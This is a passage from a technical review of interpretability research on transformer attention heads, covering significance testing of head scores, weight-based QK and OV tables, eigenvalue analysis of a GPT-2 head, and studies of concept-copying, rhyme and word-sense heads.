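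When a score does produce borderline p-values, the number of heads matters. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a given function, about seven would still pass a test at the 0.05 level by chance. *The Anxiety of Influence* therefore divides 0.05 by 144 and requires p-values below about 0.00035. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a permutation test that accounts for how the heads' scores are related. Each pair of prompts gives every head a score, which should be positive as often as negative if the head does nothing relevant. The test flips the signs of the scores for randomly chosen pairs, recalculates every head's mean and records the highest mean in the model. After 5,000 rounds, a head counts as significant if its real mean exceeds 95% of these maxima. If no head had the function, the test would have a 5% chance of labelling any.

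These corrections account for the number of heads, but not for researchers' choice of scores and thresholds. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined the heads in Google's Gemma 4 31B whose ablation did the most damage on four tasks. Four of these heads ranked among the top 38 of 192 on a score for copying text, which has a 0.0013 probability of happening by chance. After allowing for a choice among three scores and three cut-offs, the paper obtained 0.013. The calculation also leaves out a fifth head that met the same ablation criterion but ranked only 114th. Including it raises the original 0.0013 to 0.006.

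Tests on groups of heads also need a suitable comparison. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. It compared each group of supposedly visual heads with 20 random groups that had the same number of heads in each layer, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. Because the study tested 12 settings, the strictest corrected threshold was 0.05/12, or about 0.004. No result could have reached that threshold with fewer than 239 random groups.

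A label can be wrong even when its p-value is very low. *The Anxiety of Influence* also compared its four candidate heads with 10,000 random groups of four, and none responded as selectively to repeated tokens. But one of the four candidates was the layer 3 head that turned out to attend to all the earlier text.

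## What can be read from a head's weights alone?

All six steps involve running text through a model, so their results depend on the text. A head's weights are the same for any text, and one can use them to calculate how the head would treat every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that appear in no test text.

### One table for each circuit

Write $e_s$ for the embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ for the vector that gives the logit of token $t$. Elhage and colleagues proposed turning each of a head's two circuits into a table with a row and a column for every token. Leaving out position and scaling, the entries are

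$$A_{s,t}=e_s^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_t,\qquad M_{s,t}=u_t^{\top}W_{OV}\,e_s .$$

A head's weights determine two tables, each with one entry for every ordered pair of tokens $(s, t)$. The first gives the attention score from a query token $s$ to a key token $t$. The second gives how much the head directly raises the logit of $t$ when all its attention is on $s$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look at selected parts.

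After the first layer, heads no longer read raw embeddings. We can partly correct for this by replacing each embedding $e_s$ with $x_s = e_s + \mathrm{MLP}(e_s)$, using the first MLP. This needs no surrounding text because an MLP handles each position separately.

### A head that attends from "cat" to "dog" but not to "cat"

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small (layer 1, head 5, counting from zero) shows how much such a table can explain. It attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", from "red" to "blue" and "green", and from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It does not attend from "cat" to "cat", even if the word appears several times. If the text has no other member of the category, the head attends to the start marker. An earlier survey of every head in GPT-2 small had described this one only loosely, as dealing with succession or related pairs.

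The behaviour shows clearly on a shuffled list of colours, animals, numbers and moods. For each word, let $P$ be the total attention on other members of its category, excluding copies of the word itself. The average of $-\log P$ measures how far a head departs from the pattern. It is 0.22 if $P$ is always 0.8, and 2.3 if $P$ is always 0.1. L1H5 has by far the lowest average of any head in the model.

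Four components come before this head: the token embedding, the position embedding, the first attention layer and the first MLP. Ablating the position embedding or the first attention layer hardly changes the head's attention pattern, while ablating the token embedding or the first MLP disrupts it. Only the first attention layer could have brought in information from other words. The head therefore responds to token identity alone, and the table of $x_s^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_t$ should show which tokens it tends to attend to from each token.

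The table does show the same pattern. The highest scores in the row for "red" belong to other colours, such as "Green", "Blue" and "Yellow", not to "red" or "RED". The score for "east" with "Eastern" is also low. On average, the score is highest for pairs of tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and falls at higher similarities. When an algorithm grouped 3,000 common English tokens by their scores, the groups formed sensible categories.

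### Splitting the QK matrix

Any square matrix $W$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S=\tfrac12(W+W^{\top})$ and a skew-symmetric part $T=\tfrac12(W-W^{\top})$. $S$ contributes the same amount to the attention score from "cat" to "dog" as to the score from "dog" to "cat", while $T$ contributes opposite amounts. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) therefore treats $S$ as capturing mutual similarity of content and $T$ one-way attention.

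$T$ cannot affect a token's score with itself, because $x^{\top}Tx$ equals its own transpose, $x^{\top}T^{\top}x$, which is $-x^{\top}Tx$, so it is zero. In L1H5, $S$ alone reproduces both the attention within categories and the low scores of tokens with themselves, and $T$ has little effect. This direct comparison is better evidence than the sizes of the two parts, since their largest singular values (the most that each can stretch a vector) are not very different, at 1.86 and 1.35.

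Heads often lean towards symmetry. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in 14 models. Depending on the model, between 76% and 99% of heads had a larger symmetric part than expected from random query and key matrices.

### How a head can prefer a similar token to an identical one

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $p_i$, directions that it only stretches or flips, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is a sum over these directions:

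$$x^{\top}S\,y=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y).$$

When $x$ and $y$ point the same way along $p_i$, a positive $\lambda_i$ raises the score and a negative $\lambda_i$ lowers it. A negative $\lambda_i$ raises the score when they point in opposite directions along $p_i$.

Suppose $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$, where the first coordinate encodes a token's category and the second encodes which member of the category it is. Let $x=(1,\,0.5)$ be "cat", $y=(1,\,-0.5)$ be "dog" and $z=(-1,\,0.5)$ be a colour. The score of "cat" with itself is $1-0.25=0.75$. Its score with "dog" is higher, $1+0.25=1.25$, because they share a category but differ in member. Its score with the colour is $-1-0.25=-1.25$. If these are the only key positions, 59% of the attention from "cat" goes to "dog", 36% to "cat" itself and 5% to the colour.

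Multiplying the negative eigenvalue by a factor $\alpha$ shows what it contributes:

| $\alpha$ | "cat" with "cat" | "cat" with "dog" | "cat" with the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.725 | 1.275 | −1.275 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The same change has a similar effect on L1H5. When the head's negative eigenvalues are multiplied by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 in turn, each token's score with itself rises as the factor falls, while the categories remain visible in the table. This is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues suppress attention to the same token. But the test recalculates only the table of scores, not the model's predictions or what the head writes, so we still don't know what the model uses the head for.

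One can also prove that some negative eigenvalue is necessary. If $S$ had none, then $(x-y)^{\top}S\,(x-y)$ could not be negative, and multiplying this out gives

$$x^{\top}S\,y\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(x^{\top}S\,x+y^{\top}S\,y\right).$$

*Your Query Is My Key* (2026) notes that if a head used the same matrix for queries and keys, a token's score with itself would be a squared length, which is never negative. The score between "cat" and "dog" could then never be higher than both "cat"'s score with itself and "dog"'s score with itself. Separate query and key matrices remove this restriction.

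### Why the count of 33 does not explain the behaviour

According to O'Desky, Migliarini counted 33 negative eigenvalues among 64 for this head and proposed that negative eigenvalues cause the suppression. The count covers only the 64 largest eigenvalues by magnitude. The symmetric part has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, and exactly 64 of them are negative, so a count of 33 out of 64 does not show that the head is unusual.

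The same balance held in all 9,512 heads that O'Desky checked, and it follows from how heads are built. A token's score with itself is the dot product of its query and its key, which one can rewrite as a difference of two squared lengths:

$$(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Kx)=\tfrac14\lVert (W_Q+W_K)x\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert (W_Q-W_K)x\rVert^2 .$$

Queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 entries, so the first term is a sum of 64 squares and the second subtracts 64 more. These squares almost never depend on each other in a stream with 768 dimensions, so the matrix almost always has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. A head with random weights and a head that attends strongly to copies of the current token would both have this same count.

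Heads can differ in how large their negative eigenvalues are and in how the token vectors lie relative to the corresponding eigenvectors. The rescaling test still counts as evidence because it changes the sizes of the eigenvalues. O'Desky also sorted heads by whether the positive or the negative side is stronger. In GPT-2 small, the positive side is stronger in 37% of heads, the negative side is stronger in 29%, and the two are nearly even in 34%, but O'Desky cautions that such measures do not by themselves identify what a head computes. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also uses eigenvalue size. In a very small model, it interprets an eigenvalue of about −17.5 in one head's QK matrix as strong suppression and one of about −5.2 in another head's as moderate suppression.

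### Twenty relations in six models

Understanding L1H5 took a detailed study, which is impractical to repeat for every head in a large model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that covers all of them. MAPS uses the second table, $M$, so it describes what heads write. For most of the models, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the first MLP before calculating $M$.

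They collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as country to capital ("Chile", "Santiago"), word to antonym, word to first letter, and English to Spanish. A head's score for a relation $R$ is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

$$\phi_R=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(s,t)\text{ in }R\text{ with }t\text{ in the top }k\text{ of row }s}{\text{number of pairs in }R}.$$

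For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, which is six hits for a relation with 40 pairs. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones almost never passed this threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented some relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

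They also searched for suppression by looking for the second token among the lowest entries in the row. Between 20% and 36% of the heads with a relation suppressed at least one. The relation that depends on sound, from a word to its homophone ("steal", "steel"), appeared in only two heads, both in Llama-3.1 70B. However, this test would miss any head that attends by sound without writing homophones.

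### Do the scores predict what heads do on text?

Elhelo and Geva checked the scores against the running models in two ways. First, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head's output promoted at the last position. They did this once with the head's attention restricted to the word itself and once with its normal attention. Second, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured accuracy on a task that needs the relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

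| Relation | Correlation, word alone | Correlation, normal attention | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying a name | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
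| Object to category | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The damage was mostly specific to the relation. Accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 0.9 without the capital heads, but fell from 0.92 to 0.63 without the comparative heads. Elhelo and Geva chose other tasks that share few heads with the relation being tested, so the damage looks somewhat more specific than it would on arbitrary tasks.

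These results are about groups of heads. In the capital test, 75 heads were removed, although only 31 met the 15% threshold. In Llama-3.1 70B, the effect was often much weaker. Removing 133 heads only lowered accuracy on country to language from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 heads had no effect on noun to pronoun. The table may list the wrong heads for these relations, or the model may have other ways to reach the answer.

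### Automatic descriptions

To search beyond the 20 relations, Elhelo and Geva found the 30 tokens that a head's OV matrix amplifies most, measured by $\lVert W_{OV}\,e_s\rVert/\lVert e_s\rVert$. They then listed the five highest entries in each token's row and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps "retinal" to "eye" and "caries" to "dental", and a third completes "inhib" to "inhibition".

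GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 such heads and found that 38% had semantic functions, 36% had algorithmic functions such as capitalising a word, and 26% had linguistic functions such as completing a word.

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether a head had a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the sampled heads, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see. Since GPT-4o described a pattern for roughly 62% of heads, more than a quarter of its descriptions may be unfounded. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o rarely missed it. But the students may also have seen patterns that were not there, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people readily see themes in lists for random directions. Elhelo and Geva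 used random matrices to check their 20 relations, but not these descriptions.

### Directions within a head and across heads

Much of the later work breaks a head into smaller parts. A singular value decomposition writes the OV matrix as

$$W_{OV}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,b_i\,a_i^{\top},$$

where each term reads the input along one direction $a_i$ and writes along another, $b_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this to interpret heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, without any input data. *Beyond Components* (2025) assigns different functions to different directions in the same head. By scaling and swapping a few OV directions, it changed which gendered pronoun a model predicted. It also uses masks trained on particular tasks to decide which directions matter, so it does not rely on weights alone.

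MAPS leaves out the QK circuit. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) combines the QK and OV circuits and treats a head as a set of channels. Information passes from one token to another only if the two tokens match a pair of strong QK directions and the attended token also matches a strong OV direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the subspaces that different heads use. This can reveal related heads even when nobody knows what they do.

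A single head may also be too small a unit to analyse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components, which in attention layers usually extend over several heads. Among other behaviours, it studies attention to the previous token, one of the simplest functions a head can have. If even this function is spread over several heads, a table for one of them shows only part of the computation.

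### What the tables leave out

The table $M$ shows what a head would write from a token, but not whether the head will attend to it, which depends on the prompt. The weights of head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small give it a score of 0.88 for copying names. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name in 23% of cases. On a prompt with examples of names being repeated, it did so in 92%.

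The tables also describe everything in terms of vocabulary items. Elhelo and Geva note that MAPS is likely to miss idioms and positional features, and that it is less informative about early layers. GPT-4o found patterns in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20–60% of heads in the early and last layers. Early heads often write information for later heads to use, as the head that feeds an induction head does, and this information need not resemble any token.

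Attention is easier to read from the weights in the earliest heads, because these heads work directly on embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weights to split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into separate terms. Some terms explain why the heads favour nearby tokens, and others explain how the heads link the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split.

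The most serious limitation for semantic heads is that each token has only one row, which cannot reflect what earlier layers add from context. The row for "bank" is the same whether the text is about a river or a loan. L1H5 is semantic in that its scores follow relations between word types, and a table can describe it because context hardly affects it. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppresses members of the same set also avoids close matches, but no such table could predict its attention from "Ivory" to "a".

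A table can still be useful when the model has to combine the meaning of several tokens into something similar to a single word. Elhelo and Geva tested 11 relations on names and words that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the scores predicted the heads' outputs about as well as they did for single tokens, or better.

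## Which heads match text by something other than the exact word?

Elhelo and Geva's scores held for many names that the tokeniser splits into several tokens, so a model can apparently handle such a name as a unit. A literal induction head can't, because it copies only one token at a time. It can't help translate "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", since the two share no tokens and may differ in token count.

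A head can depart from literal copying in two ways. Its QK circuit may find an earlier word by meaning, sound or position in a list rather than by identity, or its OV circuit may write something other than the token it attends to, such as a word's meaning. Evidence that a head does one is not evidence that it does the other.

### A test for copying whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They reasoned that such a head should raise the probability of the word's second token as well as its first.

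Their prompts begin with random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, for example "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, and the prompt stops after "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so "waxwing" no longer occurs there. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt and recorded one head's output at the position just before the final "w". They copied this output into the same position of the corrupted run and measured whether "ax" became more likely one position later. The average change is the head's concept copying score:

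$$\text{concept copying}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted, head patched})-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted})\Big),$$

where $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and $c_2$ is a name's second token.

A literal induction head should score close to zero on this test. At the patched position it promotes "w", which the prompt already contains, and this doesn't help the model choose "ax" over other continuations. To find literal copying, Feucht and colleagues replaced the names with random tokens and measured the change in the probability of the first random token, $r_1$. They call the average change the token copying score.

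Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The scores were uncorrelated in one model and negatively correlated in the other three. The top concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the top token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. As a control, they measured the probability of the second token in a random sequence. The largest effects of single heads were at most a third as large as for names, so the concept heads do not simply copy any two tokens in a row.

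The effects of single heads are tiny, however. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times the score of the next head. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than as evidence that any one of them copies a word. The evidence for concept heads comes mainly from experiments with groups of heads.

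The test also provides little evidence of how these heads find a word, because the random tokens before "waxwing" repeat exactly and a head could locate the word by literal matching. The test distinguishes concept heads by how much they copy.

### The next token or the end of the word

We would expect a head that copies whole words to attend to a word's last token, because several earlier studies found that models store information about a name there. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, a repeated phrase ends in "the windowpane", and "windowpane" splits into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". At the second "the", the top token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while the top concept heads attend to "ane".

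To measure this, they inserted names of two to five tokens into repeated random text and recorded each head's attention to the name's last token. For comparison, they recorded its attention to the next token in purely random text. Both measures use value-weighted attention, which gives less weight to attention sinks. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlated with attention to the name's last token at 0.44. The attention measures account for about 40% and 19% of the variance in the copying scores.

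Some heads copy both individual tokens and whole words. Head 2 in layer 11 has the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b, but it also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. The two roles may also be related through training, since some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier on, although this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

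### Removing one route at a time

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages over random documents. They tested the model on numbered lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that repeats the words in another form, such as their English translations. The second list stops before the tenth item, which the model has to supply. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7b.

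| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Stays high | Stays high |
| Changing words to capitals | Stays high | Stays high |

Models can still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because they can copy "peacoat" token by token or as a whole word. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a theory of human reading with one route from letters to sounds and another from letters directly to meaning. A patient who lost the first route after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

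Models without their token heads made similar errors, paraphrasing text they were supposed to copy. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from each model, enough to cause paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. Llama-2-7b, given a literary sentence, kept the meaning but changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved several phrases. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, and was the only model whose rewritten code was correct. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur. When OLMo had to write out a whole word list without these heads, it produced none of the words.

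The two groups of heads might differ only in the length of the words they handle, because researchers identified the concept heads from names with several tokens, and many words in the translation task also have several. To test this, Feucht and colleagues repeated some of the ablations on Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed length. The separation was clearest for words of two or three tokens. It was weaker but still visible for single-token words, where removing the concept heads harmed translation less, so token heads may help translate those words. Word length therefore explains only part of the difference between the two groups.

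The evidence for two independent routes is weaker in other models. In OLMo, removing concept heads also impaired the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, removing token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, which should not happen if the routes are independent. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two types of induction may not have fully separated.

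### Is the copied meaning tied to a language?

The ablations do not show why translation fails without concept heads. The model may have lost the meaning of the word, or it may have lost the information that the task is translation. The second possibility is a real concern because, in both Llama models, the top concept head also ranks first at carrying the prompt's task.

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to test what concept heads carry. They wrote two prompts, each starting with five examples. The first asks for the Italian translation of a Spanish word, and the second asks for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. They then copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the last position of the first prompt into the second. When the Spanish word meant "child", Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". This suggests that the heads carried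 the word's meaning, because the model should have answered in Italian if they had carried either the translation task or the Italian word itself.

The heads therefore carry something that the model can express in more than one language, which is hard to explain by literal copying. The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the heads in Llama-2-7b, so it does not show that any single head carries a complete meaning. It also varied between sets of languages. The scoring was somewhat generous, since it accepted any answer that contained the target or was part of it.

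The OV matrices of the same heads support this interpretation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and called the sum $L$. They applied it to the model's internal vectors for words and tested analogies such as

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}}-L\,x_{\text{Greece}}+L\,x_{\text{China}}\approx L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}.$$

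An answer counted as correct if the right word was nearer than any other word in the task. Accuracy reached 80%, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The matrices of the top token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both sets of matrices could turn a singular noun into a plural, but only the token heads' matrices worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches", where the ending mostly reflects grammatical agreement.

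For most tasks, the chosen heads also did better than the sum of all the OV matrices in the model, so the improvement depends on which heads are used. This result shows what the matrices preserve when a researcher applies them to a word, but the model does not necessarily use them to solve analogies.

### How far back can a model match by meaning?

A model can use a copied meaning only if it first finds the right word. Oskin tested this by hiding an item and three decoys of the same form in a long text, then asking about the item. Some questions used the exact word attached to the item, while others described it without sharing any content word, for example by asking about "the pet" when the text mentions a cat.

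When the item was about a thousand tokens back, models answered at least 90% of the descriptive questions correctly. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they answered between 0 and 16% correctly, and even a model with 70 billion parameters did no better. On exact-word questions, Mistral-7B was still right about 90% of the time at 32,000 tokens, as was Llama-3.1-70B at 128,000 tokens.

Oskin considers his results consistent with the two routes that Feucht and colleagues propose, but the failures could come from heads that cannot match a description at long range or from some other part of the process. The failures do suggest caution about extending results from short prompts, since concept heads may work well on the short word lists that Feucht and colleagues used and still fail in a book-length text.

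### The head that links "gleam" to "dream"

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose QK circuit matches text inexactly. They were looking through induction heads, and this one sometimes showed ordinary induction. For example, at the end of "I'm", it attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". In one poem, its strongest attention was from the second token of "gleam", a word that had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

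They split both the attention score and the head's output into pairs of features. The table compares the strongest pairs with those expected in a literal induction head.

| | Literal induction | "gleam" and "dream" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the query position | The current token is X | An "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Feature at the key position | The token after X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
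| Feature that the OV circuit reads | The current token is Y | The current token is a line break |
| What the head promotes | Y | A line break |

Only the first two rows differ in kind. The QK circuit matches a vowel sound instead of a particular token. Once the head attends to the line break, its OV circuit copies that line break, as a literal induction head would. In this example, the head helps the model predict that the line ends after "gleam". It does not help choose the rhyme, because "gleam" is already in the text.

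A line break has no vowel, so an earlier component must have moved information about the sound of "dream" to the next position, much as an earlier head does in literal induction.

It is less certain that the head matches by sound, because "dream" and "gleam" also share their last three letters and the feature names are interpretations. A better test would replace "dream" with "scheme", which has the same vowel sound but a different spelling, and with "bread", which has the letters "ea" but a different sound. Luger and colleagues support their explanation of this head with attributions for this pair of positions, not with an intervention.

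They also found fuzzy induction heads that match

- words with their translations in another language,
- words with their antonyms,
- the first item of one list with the first item of another,
- kinship terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle".

These heads are easy to miss because the usual induction score counts a match only when the earlier token is identical to the current one. A head that mostly matches words with their translations could therefore score low. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend to match more loosely. This is consistent with the limited information available to the earliest heads.

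### Heads that carry a rhyme

Experiments on open models give stronger evidence that heads handle sound, though the sound information here is in the heads' output. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with no access to audio. They trained a probe to predict a word's speech sounds from its token embedding. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when trained on random embeddings.

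The probe gives a direction for each sound, so they also changed the embeddings by subtracting the direction for the vowel in "leet" and adding the one for the vowel in "let". As they made this change larger, the model's suggested rhymes for "leet" tended to switch to words with the new vowel, which shows that the model uses this vowel information when it rhymes.

McLaughlin and colleagues asked the model for words that rhyme with "clean" or "track" and patched outputs between the two runs. On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two answers, head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48, the next component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. It could find that word by position alone, because the prompt always puts it in the same place. But the head's output promotes tokens that sound similar to the word, including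 some in other scripts, such as an Arabic token pronounced "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi one pronounced "een" for "clean". Shared letters cannot explain these matches, so they are better evidence of matching by sound than "dream" and "gleam" are.

McLaughlin and colleagues also inspected the head's output by hand for 100 words. They called an output coherent if at least five of the ten tokens it promoted most contained sounds similar to the target rhyme. The model found a correct rhyme for 55 of the 80 words with coherent outputs and for none of the other 20. This suggests that the model needs the head's information about sound to rhyme, but that this information alone is not enough. The sample is small, though, and a word that is hard to pronounce from its spelling might cause both an incoherent output and a failed rhyme.

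Two heads in layer 14 attend in almost the same way as the one in layer 12. When McLaughlin and colleagues ablated all three, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. It tended to build one from two tokens, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and the results did not always rhyme. If any one of the three remained, the model rhymed as before. Ablating only the layer 12 head would therefore have shown no loss, even though that head stood out in the patching test.

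Rhyming poetry is harder, because the model has to keep track of the rhyme while it writes the rest of the line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed the rhyme that a model was preparing. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average internal vector at the end of lines with one rhyme from the average for the other. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at the end of a poem's first line. When the first line ended in "reddish brick", Google's Gemma2 9B originally favoured ending the second with "every trick". After the change towards words like "pain", it favoured "sun and rain", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

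Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, transmit most of this effect. Maar and colleagues left the first line unchanged and only gave these two heads the outputs that they had produced in the altered run. In the "brick" example, the difference in logits between the new ending and the old one was −2.6 in the normal run and 5.48 in the altered run. Patching the two heads raised it to 4.61, which recovers

$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)}=89\%$$

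of the effect. In the other three couplets they analysed, the figure was between 59% and 93%.

These heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it from every position in the second line. Their attention pattern hardly changes, yet they affect the prediction only at some positions, usually near the end of the line. Like the head in Llama, they carry information about the rhyme but don't use rhyme to choose where to attend. They had little effect when the same model planned an answer to a question, so they don't seem to be general planning heads. But four couplets are a small sample, and the rhyming words in these experiments usually share a suffix as well as a sound.

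### "Marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"

A head may also help to establish what a word means. *Start Making Sense(s)* studied this in Pythia with sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the word before "lamb" shows whether it is food or an animal. People had rated how closely the repeated word's two meanings were related in 504 such pairs of sentences. For each pair, the study measured the distance between the model's two vectors for that word. The share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explained, $R^2$, was 0.15 in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and 0.524 in the model with 410 million. The human level was 0.64.

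Pythia's intermediate versions allow individual heads to be followed during training. In the 14-million-parameter model, $R^2$ rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend more from "lamb" to the word before it. By the end of training, an average of 76% of one head's attention from "lamb" went to the preceding word. Across the two models, changes in a head's attention accounted for up to 77% of the variance in $R^2$ over training.

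The correlation can't show that these heads caused the improvement, because many things improve as a model trains, and any two of them will be correlated. In the 14-million-parameter model, the logarithm of the number of training steps alone explained about 85% of the variance in $R^2$. The heads might have developed alongside the improvement, or both might depend on a change elsewhere in the model.

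Changing the sentences ruled out some candidates. When a phrase was inserted, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head that had given the informative word 76% of its attention mostly attended to "of", so it was largely following position. The other head in layer 3 still attended to "friendly", but neither head generalised to sentences where a verb or another noun determines the meaning, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". In the 410-million-parameter model, a few heads attended to the informative word in all of these settings.

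The study also set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that their attention no longer depended on the text, and compared the effect with the same change to other heads in the same layers. In the 14-million model, changing the two layer 3 heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than changing the control heads, about a fifth of the intact model's value. Resetting the matrices to their values near the start of training had a larger effect, of 0.05. These heads therefore contribute to separating the two meanings of "lamb", even though at least one of them mostly follows position.

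In the 410-million-parameter model, where the heads' attention looked more abstract, changing the six best candidates lowered $R^2$ by only about 0.001 more than changing the controls, averaged over layers. By the end of training, the later layers showed no difference, including the layer that best matched human ratings. The study suggests that other heads overlap with these six, which is plausible in a model with 384 heads, but it did not test this by removing larger groups. The evidence is therefore strongest for the heads that look least like general disambiguation heads.

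The ablations used only the original sentences, in which the informative word comes directly before the noun, so they do not test whether a head is useful when that word is further away. The study also did not test whether the heads respond to ambiguity. This could be tested by comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" has only one likely meaning. If the heads attend to "marinated" equally in both, that would support the study's suggestion that they specialise in modifiers.

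## Do some heads track abstract roles or the task at hand?

Real words make it hard to tell whether a head responds to ambiguity or only to modifiers, because "marinated" and "lamb" have their own meanings and associations. Arbitrary tokens have almost none. If a head does the same thing whichever tokens fill a pattern, then neither word identity nor how often words occur together can explain its behaviour. But literal induction heads also work on random tokens, so a good test must not be solvable by literal copying.

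### A pattern filled with arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a kind of pattern that psychologists have used to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. A prompt gives two complete examples and one incomplete one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The rule here is ABA, where the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "ixe". Literal induction doesn't help with this prompt, because five different tokens have followed "^" and none is "ks". Meta's Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

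Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each with its own type of head.

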